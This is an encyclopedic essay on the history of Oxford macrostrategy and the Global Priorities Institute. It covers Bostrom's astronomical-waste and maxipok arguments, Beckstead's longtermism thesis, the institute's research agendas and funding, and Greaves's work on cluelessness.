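# Global Priorities Research as the Academic Successor to Oxford Macrostrategy

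## Macrostrategy at Oxford, 2003–2014

Macrostrategy is research on how present actions affect humanity's very long-term prospects, and on which considerations should guide large-scale priorities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pioneered it at the University of Oxford, where it became a core area of the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. Global priorities research is a closely related academic field that studies how to do the most good with limited resources. Between 2018 and July 2025, Oxford's Global Priorities Institute worked through many of the questions Bostrom's group had raised, through academic philosophy and economics, and later psychology. In *Macrostrategy research*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours regrets that people working in the area have no single agreed term for it.

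The idea common to both centres is that humanity could last for millions of years or longer and spread far beyond Earth. In that case, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and an action that slightly changes the odds of such a future might do more good than one that helps a great many people today. Whether that follows, and what a government or foundation should do if it does, depends on assumptions about value and probability that the early Oxford texts mostly covered only briefly.

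Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom received only a small portion, enough to pay a few people for three years, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Anders Sandberg, one of the first of them, wrote a history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that came out on the day the institute announced its closure. According to Sandberg, the institute in its early years had three salaried researchers besides the director, worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement because an EU grant paid for it, and was under strong pressure to publish papers that other academics would recognise as academic. Artificial intelligence became a major focus only from about 2010. The members' own interests were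 not in the standard rewards of a philosophy career. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". That difference helps to explain the form of the texts below, which include a short article, a rule of thumb, and a conference talk that its speaker called a work in progress. A doctoral student in New Jersey wrote the long and careful treatment.

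### Expected value, the total view and existential risk

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, while another is certain to save 50. The expected values are 100 and 50 lives, so someone who ranks actions by expected value picks the first. The same method applies however small the probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion people, with an expected value of 1,000 lives, ranks above both.

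On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. A happy person who would not otherwise have existed therefore adds to the value of the world, just as an improvement in an existing person's life does. Many people reject this. On person-affecting views, only the wellbeing of people who exist or will exist anyway counts, and an empty future does not harm people who are never born.

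An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A civilisation can therefore suffer an existential catastrophe without going extinct, for example by surviving for a billion years under an unshakeable tyranny, or by settling the galaxy and doing nothing worthwhile with it.

### *Astronomical Waste*

Two years before the institute opened, while he held a postdoctoral award at Oxford, Bostrom combined these ideas in a seven-page article for the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) noted that stars are now giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to sustain people with worthwhile lives. Each year that nobody uses this energy has an opportunity cost, which he set out to measure in lives.

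The astronomer Milan Ćirković had estimated the loss at $10^{46}$ or more potential lives per century in the local supercluster of galaxies. He thought this a poor lower bound because it assumed that a civilisation could put all of the lost entropy to productive use, and no known technology comes close to that. For his own figure, he multiplied the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, about $10^{13}$, by the number of human minds that a computer around each star could simulate. A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology might perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps $10^{17}$ or fewer. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star.

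| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Virgo Supercluster | $10^{13}$ | $10^{13}$ |
| People per star | $10^{42} / 10^{17} = 10^{25}$ | $10^{10}$ |
| People alive at one time | $10^{38}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| Lives lost per century of delay, at about a century per life | $10^{38}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about $3 \times 10^{28}$ | about $3 \times 10^{13}$ |

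A century has roughly $3 \times 10^{9}$ seconds, and Bostrom rounds the last row to $10^{29}$ and "over $10^{13}$". Every input is a guess, and his two answers differ by fifteen orders of magnitude. This didn't matter to him because he needed only that the numbers be huge. Even by the smaller estimate, a one-second delay means that more than ten trillion people never live.

Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technological progress. Settling the supercluster even one second sooner would add far more lives than ordinary charity saves, which seems to favor speed. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades, so the chance of never settling the supercluster matters far more than the loss from settling it late. He wrote that reducing existential risk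 by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

He did not print the calculation, but it is easy to supply. Let $T$ be the number of years for which the resources stay usable, $v$ the value that a settled civilisation produces per year, $p$ the probability that humanity gets that far, and $d$ a delay in years. The expected value of the future is then

$$p \, v \, (T - d).$$

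Now compare business as usual, worth $p\,v\,T$, with a safer and slower path that raises the probability by $\Delta p$ and costs $d$ years. The two are equally good when

$$d = T \cdot \frac{\Delta p}{p + \Delta p}.$$

Since the probability $p + \Delta p$ cannot exceed 1, the acceptable delay is at least $T \cdot \Delta p$. If $T$ is one billion years and $\Delta p$ is 0.01, that minimum is 10 million years. The acceptable delay is longer if $T$ is several billion years or the chance of success is well below 1. In terms of lives, a billion years is $10^{7}$ centuries, which at $10^{38}$ lives per century makes $10^{45}$ lives. One per cent of that is $10^{43}$, the number of lives lost in a delay of 10 million years ($10^{5}$ centuries).

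The value per year, $v$, cancels out of the formula, so shrinking Bostrom's population figures by any factor leaves the exchange rate between safety and speed unchanged. The result does depend on a very long $T$, a roughly steady yield over that time, and the assumption that no later disaster wipes out the extra percentage point in the chance of success. By the same formula, a ten-year delay breaks even if it lowers existential risk by $10^{-8}$, a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

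Bostrom's conclusion extends beyond utilitarians to anyone who adds up value across people without giving less weight to one person because many others are also happy, and who does not discount the future by much. It does not extend unchanged to someone with a person-affecting view, for whom extinction is bad because it cuts short existing lives, by perhaps 40 years for each of the six billion people then alive. That is a terrible loss, but it is in the same range as poverty and disease, so she would have to compare causes in detail. Bostrom also considered a 1% chance that some people then alive would survive long enough, through life extension or a sudden leap in technology, to enjoy billions of years of subjective life. A 1% chance of a billion years is ten million expected years per person, compared with the 40 that extinction would otherwise take. Someone with a person-affecting view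 would then have a very strong reason to want safety, but also a strong reason to want speed, because she needs the technology to arrive before her contemporaries die of old age. The firm ranking of safety over speed therefore depends on the total view or something close to it.

According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, later writers typically use the article's title to mean the loss from never expanding, whereas Bostrom's subject was the loss from expanding late. The slip is understandable, because Bostrom told his readers to worry about never expanding rather than about delay.

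### Maxipok

A decade later, Bostrom restated the case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), published in *Global Policy*, arguing from the total at stake rather than from what delay would lose. His smallest estimate leaves out space travel and computer minds. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, that gives $10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of a hundred years each. He also gave lower bounds of $10^{34}$ life-years for biological humans across the accessible universe and $10^{54}$ for minds running on computers. Even on the smallest figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point has an expected value of $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{8}$ lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. The population estimate cancels when comparing safety with speed, but the claim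 that risk reduction beats ordinary good works depends on the future being large in absolute terms.

From this he derived the maxipok rule, under which anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In a talk at All Souls College in July 2014, Bostrom explained why he wanted a much simpler rule than "maximise expected value". A chess program cannot search every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the position with a crude formula for material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre. Economists similarly judge policies by output, unemployment and inequality. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, offered maxipok as this kind of scoring formula for utilitarians, and called it "clearly, at best, a rule of thumb".

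The rule rested on Bostrom's view that the present human condition is only temporarily stable. He thought that, over a long enough period, humanity will either fall below the level at which it can survive and go extinct, or reach technological maturity and begin to spread through space, after which it will probably keep going. If those are the only two possible outcomes, the probability of the good one is nearly all that matters. He named two exceptions to the rule. If some futures are far worse than extinction (he spoke of a "hell scenario"), it could be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make them less likely. There might also be less drastic ways to change the course of the future. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) has since rejected the rule because of that last exception.

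### Crucial considerations and the deliberation ladder

Most of Bostrom's 2014 talk was about a worry that maxipok does not remove. He described a hiker with a map and compass who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten her pack when she notices that the compass magnet has come loose. Her calculations were about how to travel faster, but she no longer has any reason to trust her direction. A crucial consideration is like the loose magnet, in that taking it into account would overturn one's conclusion about where to direct effort. Bostrom also gave a version for utilitarians, which defines a crucial consideration as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing some high-level subgoal, such as faster economic growth.

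When several such considerations bear on one subgoal and point in alternating directions, he called them a deliberation ladder. His example was whether to vote in a national election. A voter should vote to help put the better candidate in office. But her vote is very unlikely to decide the election, so her time is better spent elsewhere. But millions of lives depend on who wins, so even a chance of one in several million of casting the deciding vote makes voting worthwhile. But her vote can only be decisive in a close election, where about half the voters are backing the wrong candidate, so either the candidates are about equally good or voters are so bad at telling them apart that a vote carries almost no information. But she is a better judge than the typical voter. But almost everyone believes that, and studies of overconfidence suggest that the belief is weak evidence. Bostrom went on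 to the opportunity cost for someone with such rare judgement and the opinion of her friends before giving up.

Each rung adds a factor that the reasoning below it left out, and each reverses the advice. If each of the last six steps changed the answer, a person who stops at the seventh has little reason to think an eighth would not change it too. *Astronomical Waste* can be read as a short ladder of this kind: technology is good, so we should develop it quickly; but the risk of failure outweighs the losses from delay, so safety should come first; but if only existing people count, we should hurry again.

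Bostrom's group had first met the problem when considering nanotechnology. Funding it could lead to better medicine and clean energy, but also to new weapons of mass destruction, which is a reason to stop. If responsible countries stop, irresponsible ones will build it, which is a reason to continue. If the responsible countries are already ahead, more money only shortens the time left to prepare. But serious preparation may begin only once a big project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer because it starts from a lower base, so an immediate launch would give the most time to prepare. Superintelligent AI could remove the risks of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not remove the risks of AI, so it would be better to face AI first and hold nanotechnology back. Open opposition, however, would alienate the scientists whose cooperation a small group needs. Bostrom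 did not claim that this was the final consideration either.

He thought utilitarians were especially prone to such reversals. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and have learnt from the results, so the basics, such as eating, are known. Nobody has comparable experience with the cosmic future, where most of what a utilitarian cares about lies. Utilitarianism is also hard to apply to a universe that might be infinite. Humanity may be near enough to a turning point, such as the arrival of superintelligence, to glimpse it without knowing how to influence it. And researchers may have only recently acquired the tools for finding these considerations, which would lead to a burst of discoveries.

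A sceptic can reply that the ladders look worse than they are because they depict a reasoner who treats each new consideration as decisive. A careful reasoner would weigh it against the others and change their view only partly. Bostrom conceded something like this when he advised utilitarians to change their estimates less than a striking new argument seems to justify, because another one will probably come along.

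### Beckstead's dissertation

Nick Beckstead had spoken at the same conference earlier that day. He had recently joined the institute as a research fellow, as Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, noted when he interviewed him the previous July, and he had just finished a philosophy doctorate at Rutgers University under Larry Temkin. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose work had founded population ethics (the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people), gave him feedback on it. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, gave the argument a form that a philosopher could attack premise by premise:

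1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some actions open to humanity would, in expectation, shape the path along which its descendants develop in "not-ridiculously-small ways".
4. If the future's expected value is that great and some actions can shape it to that degree, then what matters most in expectation, from a global perspective, is doing what is best in expectation for that long-run path.

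The conclusion follows by simple logic, and Beckstead spends most of the dissertation defending four moral assumptions behind the second and fourth premises. Period Independence is the claim that, by and large, each period of history adds to the value of the whole independently of how other periods go. Additionality is the claim that a period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens. Temporal Impartiality is the claim that a period does not matter less because it comes later, and Risk Neutrality is the claim that uncertain prospects should be ranked by expected value. Together they imply that the value of the future grows in proportion to its length. If a good civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the expected number of good years is ten million, and they are worth ten million times as much as one good year.

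This was clearer than *Astronomical Waste*, because a person can accept all four without being a utilitarian. Beckstead then addressed views that reject them. One chapter deals with person-affecting views, which conflict with Additionality. Another deals with the view that flourishing has diminishing marginal value, so that after enough good centuries a further one adds little or nothing. Temkin, his supervisor, had proposed a version with a cap. Beckstead judged that both families of views run into extreme difficulties, for example in cases where the alternative is extinction, and could not plausibly defeat his case. He answered readers who find the conclusion too strange to believe by arguing that moral intuition is subject to bias, probably including biases that nobody has yet identified, and that the more error one expects in intuitions, the more one should rely on simple general principles.

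Beckstead's practical conclusion was broader than Bostrom's. He argued for focusing on "trajectory changes", lasting changes in how well things go, of which preventing extinction is one case. He also distinguished targeted efforts, aimed at a particular risk, from broad ones, and took seriously the ripple effects of ordinary good deeds. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, he described the importance of preventing extinction, relative to other good causes, as highly sensitive to the philosophical questions of whether it matters that future people exist and whether additional periods of flourishing have diminishing value.

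### What the early texts left unargued

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued for strong longtermism, the thesis that far-future effects are the most important feature of the most important decisions made today. They named Bostrom's article and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents, but thought the argument still lacked rigour and would benefit from weaker premises.

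The moral assumptions most obviously needed further work. Bostrom adopted the total view for his main result without discussing its best-known difficulty, which Parfit had named the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the implication that, for any population of billions with excellent lives, some vastly larger population whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better. Beckstead discussed this problem and argued for his four assumptions, but he restricted his thesis to good and bad consequences for the world in general. He left out other moral considerations, such as rights, promises, and what one owes to people suffering now, so a reader could accept the whole thesis and still deny that anyone ought to act on it.

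Tiny probabilities were a deeper problem. Bostrom argued in his 2003 article that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing, and in a footnote he set aside the possibility of infinitely many people. He did not ask whether expected value remains a sensible guide when probabilities are tiny and payoffs enormous. Beckstead took up that question and found that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis lead to fanaticism, in his version the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats any chance of a finitely good one. He also found that denying fanaticism contradicts other principles that seem obvious. He had no solution, and recommended that people go on using their inconsistent principles "tastefully". His thesis also relies on a third premise, that some actions shape the future to a degree that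 is not ridiculously small, but neither he nor Bostrom had a measurement of how far any particular grant or policy would do so. Elsewhere Beckstead called the standard empirical and decision-theoretic assumptions "admittedly debatable".

Another problem was sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad. Bostrom ended his 2014 talk with a list of things that a utilitarian might want more or less of. He favoured slower progress in computer hardware and faster progress on controlling AI, thought international peace looked good, and found it very hard to tell whether economic growth was good or bad. He imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list to save everyone time, and who may have made the world worse in expectation by speeding up AI. He admitted that he had no crisp answer for people in her position,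 but he suggested avoiding irrevocable steps, investing in more analysis, giving some weight to several moral theories at once, leaning towards nearer and more convenient goals, and building up civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely.

That advice is sensible for an institute with time to think, but less helpful to a foundation with a budget to spend this year, because investing in analysis and building capacity are themselves actions whose long-run effects might be good or bad. The 2003 calculation makes the difficulty worse. If lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a decade's delay, then unknowingly raising it by the same amount does as much harm as that delay. The later literature on complex cluelessness starts from the suspicion that nobody can tell whether they are lowering the risk or raising it.

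## Founding the Global Priorities Institute, 2017–2018

By 2017, people outside universities were giving money and choosing careers based on arguments like Bostrom's and Beckstead's. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can. The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, the latter a founder of the movement, thought that too few academics were examining these arguments.

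A month before the institute opened, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) wrote in *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* that most academics outside moral philosophy had never heard of effective altruism, and that a significant proportion of those who had were hostile. Students learnt about it from charities. The academic literature on it was small, much of it was poor, and most of it was outsiders' criticism of the movement. Greaves and MacAskill contrasted this with climate change, where a large community of experts has produced a vast body of good work and anyone ignorant of the basics looks foolish.

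They thought they could change this, because academics respond to arguments and some of the best philosophers had already shown interest. They gave the institute three tasks: to develop the movement's ideas with academic rigour, to win wide acceptance for its core tenets across academia, and to "harness the brainpower of academia" on the questions the movement cared about. A handful of researchers could not answer all these questions, so they planned to draw other academics into working on them. For the same reason, they planned to avoid neighbouring fields that already had a good literature, such as the economics of discounting, where one more paper would add little.

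They thought the most promising topics were beliefs that effective altruists widely held but nobody had defended at length, and they said they would welcome either a rigorous defence or a rigorous criticism. That offer is in some tension with the second task, since an institute that aims to win acceptance for certain tenets has a stake in whether criticism of them succeeds. Three years later, the mission statement no longer included the second task.

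On its website, the Global Priorities Institute described its niche as work that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce and that addressed the most crucial considerations, a phrase close to Bostrom's. Such work is hard to publish because its referees come from the disciplines that neglected its subject and may see no reason to care about it.

### What the field covers

Greaves and MacAskill defined global priorities research as work on the theoretical issues that arise when someone asks how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. The field is wider than macrostrategy in that its definition is not limited to the distant future. For example, a foundation choosing between preventing blindness and raising children's test scores faces the same question, and needs a common measure of benefit to answer it.

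Some of the problems in the 2017 agenda are close to ordinary economics. Suppose two donors have £1 million each and agree that the best use of money is a malaria programme that costs £1 million. After that, one would fund AI safety and the other animal welfare. Each would rather the other paid for malaria, so each has a reason to hold back, even though neither is selfish. Another topic in the agenda is mission hedging, which means investing so that one's wealth is greatest when it is most needed. Someone who gives to climate causes might buy shares in oil companies, because those shares should do well if emissions are high.

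The "if" in the definition also limits it to what would serve a certain aim. Like Beckstead's thesis, the definition includes no claim about what anyone ought to do. This made it easier for non-utilitarian philosophers to take part, since most of them think that doing good counts for something.

### The agendas of 2017 and 2020

The first agenda had eighteen topics, two of them specifically about the long-term future. Version 2.1, published in October 2020, had sixteen topics in its main text, eight of them specifically about the long-term future. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) called longtermism the main focus of the institute's own research in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, and expected it to remain so for at least a year or two. They also tagged each question in the longtermism half of the agenda with its branch of philosophy or economics. The table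 below traces seven macrostrategic questions from the first agenda to version 2.1.

| Question | December 2017 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the far future matter most? | State the argument rigorously and test it on views other than total utilitarianism | Philosophy: discounting and population ethics. Economics: when would a planner put far-future welfare first? |
| Safety or speed? | Assess the case for faster technological progress over direct efforts to avoid extinction | Economics: weigh the benefits of growth against catastrophic risk in a growth model |
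| Should tiny chances of vast value guide choices? | Ask whether maximising expected value is right in such cases | Philosophy and economics: decision theory |
| Prevent extinction or improve the path? | Compare extinction risk with small, lasting improvements | Economics: growth and catastrophic risk |
| Will the future be good? | Ask whether humanity's survival has positive expected value | Philosophy: moral uncertainty and population ethics. Economics: the "value of a statistical civilisation" |
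| What if nobody can tell help from harm? | Ask whether it is rational to do nothing | Philosophy: how to model the situation and which decision rule to use |
| Should later generations decide? | Assess a "Long Reflection" on values before humanity settles space | Philosophy: whether and how to hold one. Economics: when to defer to successors whose values may differ |

The second row shows what economists could add. *Astronomical Waste* assumes values for the chance of survival and the length of the delay. In an endogenous growth model, growth results from decisions within the model, such as how much a society spends on research. An economist can then let technology create risk and richer societies spend more on safety, and work out whether faster growth raises or lowers the total risk. The answer also depends on assumptions, but they are written as equations that another economist can change.

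The last row changed in a similar way. If humanity waits before taking an irreversible step, better-informed people will make the choice, which is a reason to wait, but those people may have different values. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party must rely on another who has more information and different goals. Greaves and colleagues asked when a planner should defer anyway, and whether institutions that span generations could narrow the gap in values.

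The definition of longtermism became more exact. In 2017 it was the view that long-run effects mainly determine the *value* of present actions, and in 2020 that they mainly determine the *differences* in value among the available actions. The change matters because a choice depends only on these differences. If two grants would both leave the distant future unchanged, that future gives no reason to prefer one to the other, even if it makes up nearly all the value of the world after either grant.

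The institute's 2017 research agenda had no section on forecasting, although it covered some forecasting problems under other headings. By 2020 the agenda had one, in which Greaves and colleagues asked how accurate past long-range forecasts had been, whether skill at forecasting a few years ahead carries over to centuries, and how quickly the effects of an action fade. These questions bear on how far any action can shape the long-run future, which Beckstead had not measured.

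Animal welfare and the question of how far people are obliged to do the most good moved to an appendix of areas that the institute would not work on in the foreseeable future, for lack of capacity. The 2020 section on longtermism also omits several of the more empirical questions from the 2017 one, which need historians, biologists and engineers at least as much as philosophers. Greaves and MacAskill had asked how likely survivors would be to rebuild civilisation if 99% of people died, whether another intelligent species would evolve if humans disappeared, and whether there were existential risks that everyone had missed.

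The 2020 section also left out the doomsday argument, according to which humanity probably won't have a vast future population, because it would be a remarkable coincidence for us to be among the very first of so many people. Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, both at the institute, still wrote working papers on the argument.

AI nearly disappeared from the questions about the long-term future between 2017 and 2020. In 2017, Greaves and MacAskill had named AI and new pathogens as the main focus of effective altruists working on extinction. They gave technical AI safety as their example of a "narrow" approach to reducing risk, and worried about the values that designers would build into a superintelligence. In 2020, AI came up in only one question about longtermism, which was whether it would speed up economic growth, and the example of a narrow approach was work on engineered pandemics.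 This left the Global Priorities Institute's questions covering AI less than Oxford macrostrategy had. The rule about neglected topics may explain part of the change, since Bostrom's institute had been working on AI for a decade.

### How the research was supposed to have an effect

Greaves and colleagues explained why a university institute might change what governments and donors do. Few governments or donors regularly ask which option would do the most good, impartially considered, partly because of politics and motivation, but also because too little rigorous work shows what such an assessment would look like. Greaves and colleagues therefore thought that a wide base of good research and more academic attention to the subject were needed before this way of setting priorities could be widely adopted.

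The institute's first step was to publish work that other academics respected. Its agendas refer to rigour and "world-class" research, and in philosophy and economics a reputation for such research depends heavily on papers in prestigious journals. According to Bowerman, Bostrom's group had preferred useful ideas to such papers, and the new institute hoped to produce both.

The institute's second step was to bring in more people through workshops, a summer fellowship for early-career researchers and a programme for economics graduates who had not yet begun a doctorate. According to its *History of GPI*, encouraging other academics to take up its questions was a separate aim from doing the research. Students who took posts elsewhere could supervise others, so the subject would no longer depend on a single institute in Oxford.

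In the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, Greaves said that policymakers and private individuals face hard choices about where to direct their efforts, and that she hoped for a world that routinely sets its priorities using evidence and reason.

The argument's weak point is its claim that academic work must come first. Greaves and colleagues themselves reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation close to effective altruism, had made about 1,000 grants worth more than $1.1 billion since 2012, and that thousands of people had changed their career plans because of 80,000 Hours. Academics had yet to explore many of the underlying ideas, so already sympathetic donors had evidently not been waiting for journal articles. The claim is more plausible for a finance ministry, whose officials do rely on standard economics, for example when they choose a discount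 rate. Influencing officials through academic research is slow, however, and works only if the research reaches a conclusion definite enough to use.

### People and neighbours

Greaves was the founding director. MacAskill and another philosopher, Mogensen, held the other two core academic posts that the university named at the launch. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and planned to work closely with the Department of Economics. It used its first large grant to hire research fellows in philosophy or economics. Nine people contributed research to the 2020 agenda, including the philosopher Christian Tarsney and the economists Philip Trammell and Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan.

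Philosophy remained the institute's stronger side. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, took over from Greaves. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she wrote that its economics had so far been largely theoretical. She wanted more empirical work, an expansion into psychology, and a look at whether the institute could contribute usefully on AI. Her earlier research had made her cautious. She had pooled studies of bed nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers, hoping to identify the best intervention, and found that the results varied widely from study to study. She reasoned that if effects are that hard to predict in such a well-studied field, they must be harder to predict elsewhere.

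The Future of Humanity Institute had also grown out of the Faculty of Philosophy, and its staff helped with the 2020 agenda. The reading lists show how the two centres' work fitted together. In 2017, Greaves and MacAskill put *Astronomical Waste* under academic literature and Bostrom's talk on crucial considerations under informal discussion within effective altruism. Much of the new institute's work consisted of turning ideas from informal discussion into academic literature.

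The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity MacAskill had co-founded, also advised on the 2020 agenda. MacAskill directed the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research as well, a separate body that supported scholars and graduate students working on these questions, including at other universities. He was a leading figure in both the effective altruism movement and the institute meant to examine its beliefs.

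### Funding

The institute opened in January 2018 with about £4 million. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry, this funding was split equally between Open Philanthropy and two private philanthropists. Oxford named the two as Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria, both investors. Ding had studied medicine, and Chandaria had trained in economics and philosophy.

Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* gives the exact sum the funder provided, including a supplement from August 2019. This is almost certainly the same money as Oxford's "over £2 million", so adding them would probably double-count it. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, also publishes records of the grants, including *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2020)* and *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)*.

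| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose or term | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | Luke Ding | over £1 million | Core academic posts | University of Oxford |
| At launch | Shamil Chandaria | £1 million | Long-term stability | University of Oxford |
| February 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £2,410,953 (about $3.11 million) | Five years; three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars | Open Philanthropy |
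| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $3,298,715 | More early-career fellows | Good Ventures |
| June 2021 | Open Philanthropy | £2,391,333 ($3.33 million) | General support over four years | Good Ventures |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | £2,005,206 (about $2.30 million) | General support over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2023 | Open Philanthropy | £2,065,000 (about $2.51 million) | Operational costs | Open Philanthropy |
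| October 2023 | Open Philanthropy | £2,395,000 ($3.08 million), in two grants | Operational costs | Open Philanthropy |

The Open Philanthropy grants total about $17.6 million. The institute had other funders, so the table gives a minimum for its income and cannot show what share came from its largest donor.

The funders had a direct interest in the answers. Ding said he had spent years trying to work out how best to use his time and money to help others, and expected the research to help people like him choose careers and donations. Beckstead, who had helped develop the argument for longtermism, had moved to Open Philanthropy, where he investigated the 2018 grant and recommended funding academic study of that argument. Open Philanthropy classified the grant as support for effective altruism. It described its 2021 grant as part of an effort to expand the community of researchers on humanity's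 long-run future, and from 2022 it classified its support under global catastrophic risks.

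## Cluelessness and sign uncertainty, from 2016

The institute's first agenda included the question of whether it could be rational to do nothing when nobody can tell whether acting would help or harm. Greaves had published on that question in 2016, before the institute existed. Bostrom had treated this uncertainty as a practical hazard in 2014, because one more crucial consideration might reverse whatever advice he gave. Greaves approached it through an older dispute in moral philosophy, and she and her colleagues turned it into a problem about how to choose when the evidence doesn't support any particular probability.

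### Lenman's objection and simple cluelessness

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman objected that an act's consequences continue for as long as history does and nobody can foresee most of them, so a consequentialist can hardly ever tell which acts are right. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives the example of Johann Kühberger, a music director at the cathedral in Passau, who told his successor that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys. If the story is true, this plainly good deed made the Nazi state possible, and so, less directly, did everything that affected when Kühberger's parents met and conceived him.

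Some philosophers had hoped that distant effects would be negligible. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the effects of an act thin out with time, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), replied with the case of someone who stops to help an old woman across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys home, which delays or hurries other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born and has different descendants, so the number of people whose existence depends on the old woman's crossing grows with each generation.

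Nor will the good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose an act has $n$ independent distant effects, each as likely to add one unit of value as to subtract one, and call their sum $S_n$. Its expected value is zero, but by the theory of random walks its typical size grows with the square root of $n$:

$$E|S_n| \approx \sqrt{2n/\pi}.$$

Ten thousand such effects leave an imbalance of about 80 units, and a million leave about 800. Greaves concluded that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

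Greaves thought this was harmless, because people can choose by expected value without knowing how things will turn out. Helping the old woman might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, through an exactly parallel chain of events, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. If each has probability $p$ and the dictator does harm $D$, these possibilities contribute $pD - pD = 0$ to the difference in expected value between the two options. The immediate benefit to the woman is not cancelled in this way, so it decides which option is better. Greaves called this simple cluelessness.

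Lenman had rejected this kind of reasoning because it relies on the Principle of Indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can contradict itself. Suppose all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. Indifference between "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while indifference among ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves answered that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Statisticians analysing a medical trial commonly start from a "flat" assumption that favours no hypothesis, and a patient who refused all such assumptions would have no reason to follow a doctor's advice. Greaves conceded that nobody yet knows how to state the correct restriction, but relied on the intuition that the restricted principle clearly covers the old woman's case. *The Cluelessness Objection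 Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave everyday cases open to the objection too.

### Bednets and complex cluelessness

Greaves's more lasting contribution was to describe cases that indifference cannot settle. In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that one option's unforeseen effects would tend to be substantially better than another's, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

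Her example was the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets and which charity evaluators regularly ranked near the top. Their standard calculation counted the deaths the nets prevent among children under five. But a child who survives will probably have children, and parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. If the population grows on balance, that could strain resources or bring benefits, and the effect on everyone else might be much larger than the value of the life saved. There are also political effects to consider. The political scientist Emily Clough had argued that when foreigners pay for clinics, governments have less reason to provide health care and citizens less reason to demand it.

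None of these arguments has an exact counterpart for the opposite conclusion. The case that the world is overpopulated rests on different evidence from the case that it is underpopulated, and no sensible principle assigns a probability of exactly one half to every claim on which the arguments are inconclusive. According to Greaves, the resulting unease leads some people who would otherwise give away much of their income to give nothing, and others to give a little in case it helps.

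### A range of credences

One answer is that a rational person has a precise probability for everything, and so should settle on a number and maximise expected value. Greaves accepted that this might turn out to be correct. On this view, two donors with the same evidence could settle on different numbers and reach opposite decisions, and neither would have reason to be uneasy.

She explored an alternative, imprecise credences, which represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of just one. When the evidence does not favour one function over another, the person keeps both. This makes "choose the highest expected value" ambiguous, because an option can have a different expected value under each function.

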